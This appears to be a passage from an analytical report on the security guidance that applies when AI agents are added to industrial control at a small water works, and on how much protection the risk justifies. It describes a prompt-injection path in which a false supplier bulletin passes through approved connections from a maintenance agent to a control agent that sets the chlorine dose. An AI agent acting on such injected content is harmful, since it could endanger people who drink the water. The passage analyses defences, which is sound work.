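The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is the most directly relevant to the water works, and the control agent's power to change set-points without approval conflicts with it. The agencies also ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log AI systems under identities distinct from those of other machines and users. They want contracts to require suppliers to disclose what AI their products contain and to let the operator switch AI features off. The guidance covers agents, but most of its examples are predictive models. Following it is voluntary.

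NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published with agencies from six other countries in January 2026, covers connections of every kind. NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) presents its eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. According to Alston & Bird's *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, the first principle is that the owner should make a business case, backed by a full risk analysis, before adding or changing a connection. The owner of the water works would then need to justify the channel from the maintenance agent to the control agent before anyone builds it, and might find that an email to the operator would work nearly as well.

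The April guide on zero trust is written mainly for US federal agencies, though it says that any organisation with OT can use it.

ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) followed in May. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically about AI agents from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). In its summary, CISA (2026) says that agents should not have "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommends layered defences, strong identity management and continuous monitoring. The control agent has access to a critical system, but only to one tool and one set-point, so this advice might permit an arrangement that the December text discourages. An owner who reads only the guidance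 on agents could miss the stricter advice for plants.

NSA followed with a sheet on zero trust for defence OT on 8 October 2026. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the sheet is meant mainly for national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but also applies to those protecting other critical infrastructure. It adds that NSA's announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, the sheet covers both the new attack surfaces that owners create by integrating AI into OT and attackers' use of AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster.

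Later US guidance may use "super intelligence" for what earlier guidance called "artificial intelligence", so a search needs both terms. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires executive branch agencies to make this change in official communications. NSA's publication list already includes a title from 16 October that uses the new term.

An industry coalition reports that no directive sets minimum practices for OT security, even for the US government's own buildings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. The coalition wants CISA to issue such a directive. Two years after the deadline for listing their networked OT and similar devices, only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirement, according to a government audit cited in the article. A directive would not bind private or local utilities,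 but the coalition hopes they would treat it as a model.

### Whether ISA/IEC 62443 already covers the risk

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards, owners divide the plant into zones and allow only the communication they have explicitly approved. If nobody has approved a connection from an embedded AI feature to the outside, the firewall will block it.

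This is a good argument about the case he describes. If a supplier adds an AI assistant to the water works' SCADA software and the assistant tries to send plant data to the supplier's cloud, a properly configured conduit blocks the transfer even if nobody knows the assistant exists. In the same article, Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, similarly says that AI does not fundamentally change how plants should manage cybersecurity.

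The argument does not extend to hostile content that arrives over an approved connection. The owner of the waterworks has allowed the maintenance agent to receive supplier documents and send proposals to the control agent. If a supplier's bulletin contains a false claim, each firewall lets it through as permitted traffic between permitted machines. A firewall can check a register number, and some can check whether a value is in range, but none can check whether a sentence about a chlorine sensor is true. Zero trust has much the same gap if it verifies only who is communicating.

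Reynolds could reply that the owner should never have approved the channel from the maintenance agent to the control agent, and a strict risk assessment might well reject it. That would be an effective use of zones, but the plant would lose the connection, and the dispute is about plants that keep their connections. An assessment that considers each link separately could also approve all of them without anyone noticing that together they lead from a supplier's website to the dosing pump.

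The 62443 series predates AI agents, but it covers more than zones and conduits, so a plant that follows all of it may have other protections against a misled agent. Reynolds's reasoning in the article, however, rests on zones and conduits, and the April guide, which is written to align with the same standards, tells owners not to buy systems that rely on segmentation or air gaps alone. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that current international AI standards mostly address office computing rather than industrial plants.

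His claim also applies only to plants that follow the standards, and many do not. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that many OT environments "don't have much of anything" and rely on an air gap that usually no longer exists. In an IBM study cited by Food Engineering, 13% of the organisations surveyed had suffered breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches affected business systems rather than plants, but they suggest that many owners would gain more from ordinary access control than from any defence specific to agents, which is partly Reynolds's point.

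In the same article, Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from direct access to production equipment and requiring human approval for any change they recommend to critical infrastructure. This advice fits the water works better than either side of the article's argument. Xona sells secure access to industrial systems, so the advice suits its business, but the government agencies give much the same advice.

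### How much protection the risk justifies

Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Waterfall, a security vendor, has little reason to undercount, but it cannot include attacks that victims never reported or recognised. Even if the true number were ten times higher, any particular small water works would be very unlikely to suffer such an attack in a given year.

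The number may be low partly because few attackers have wanted to cause physical harm. In that case, it is weak evidence of how well plants are defended. Harrington points out that criminal groups want money and hurting people is bad for business, while governments have to fear retaliation. These restraints could weaken. The industrial security company Dragos reports that several groups have moved from reconnaissance to mapping control loops and learning how to disrupt them. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries that AI will let activists and others learn the same things from public manuals. Beckett says this summer's attacks on water systems in the Midwest were attributed to Iran. The 2025 count includes none of this, and few plants had agents to attack during the period it covers.

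For a works of this size, the low probability of an attack through agents is a reason not to buy expensive protection that guards only against such attacks. Cheaper measures are easier to justify because most of them also guard against ordinary mistakes. A limit of 1.5 mg per litre in the controller's program rejects a higher setting whether it comes from an injected instruction, an agent that misreads a unit or an operator who types 10 instead of 1.0. A second chlorine sensor detects tampering, but over the life of the plant it will probably detect sensor drift far more often.

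Automatic write authority is harder to justify. The set-point at the water works may need to change a few times a month, and an operator can do that from the existing screen in less than a minute. An agent would save the owner a few minutes a month but add 15 new paths to the chlorine dose. A large process with hundreds of interacting set-points might gain enough from an agent to justify the firewall rules, limits and independent measurements it would need.
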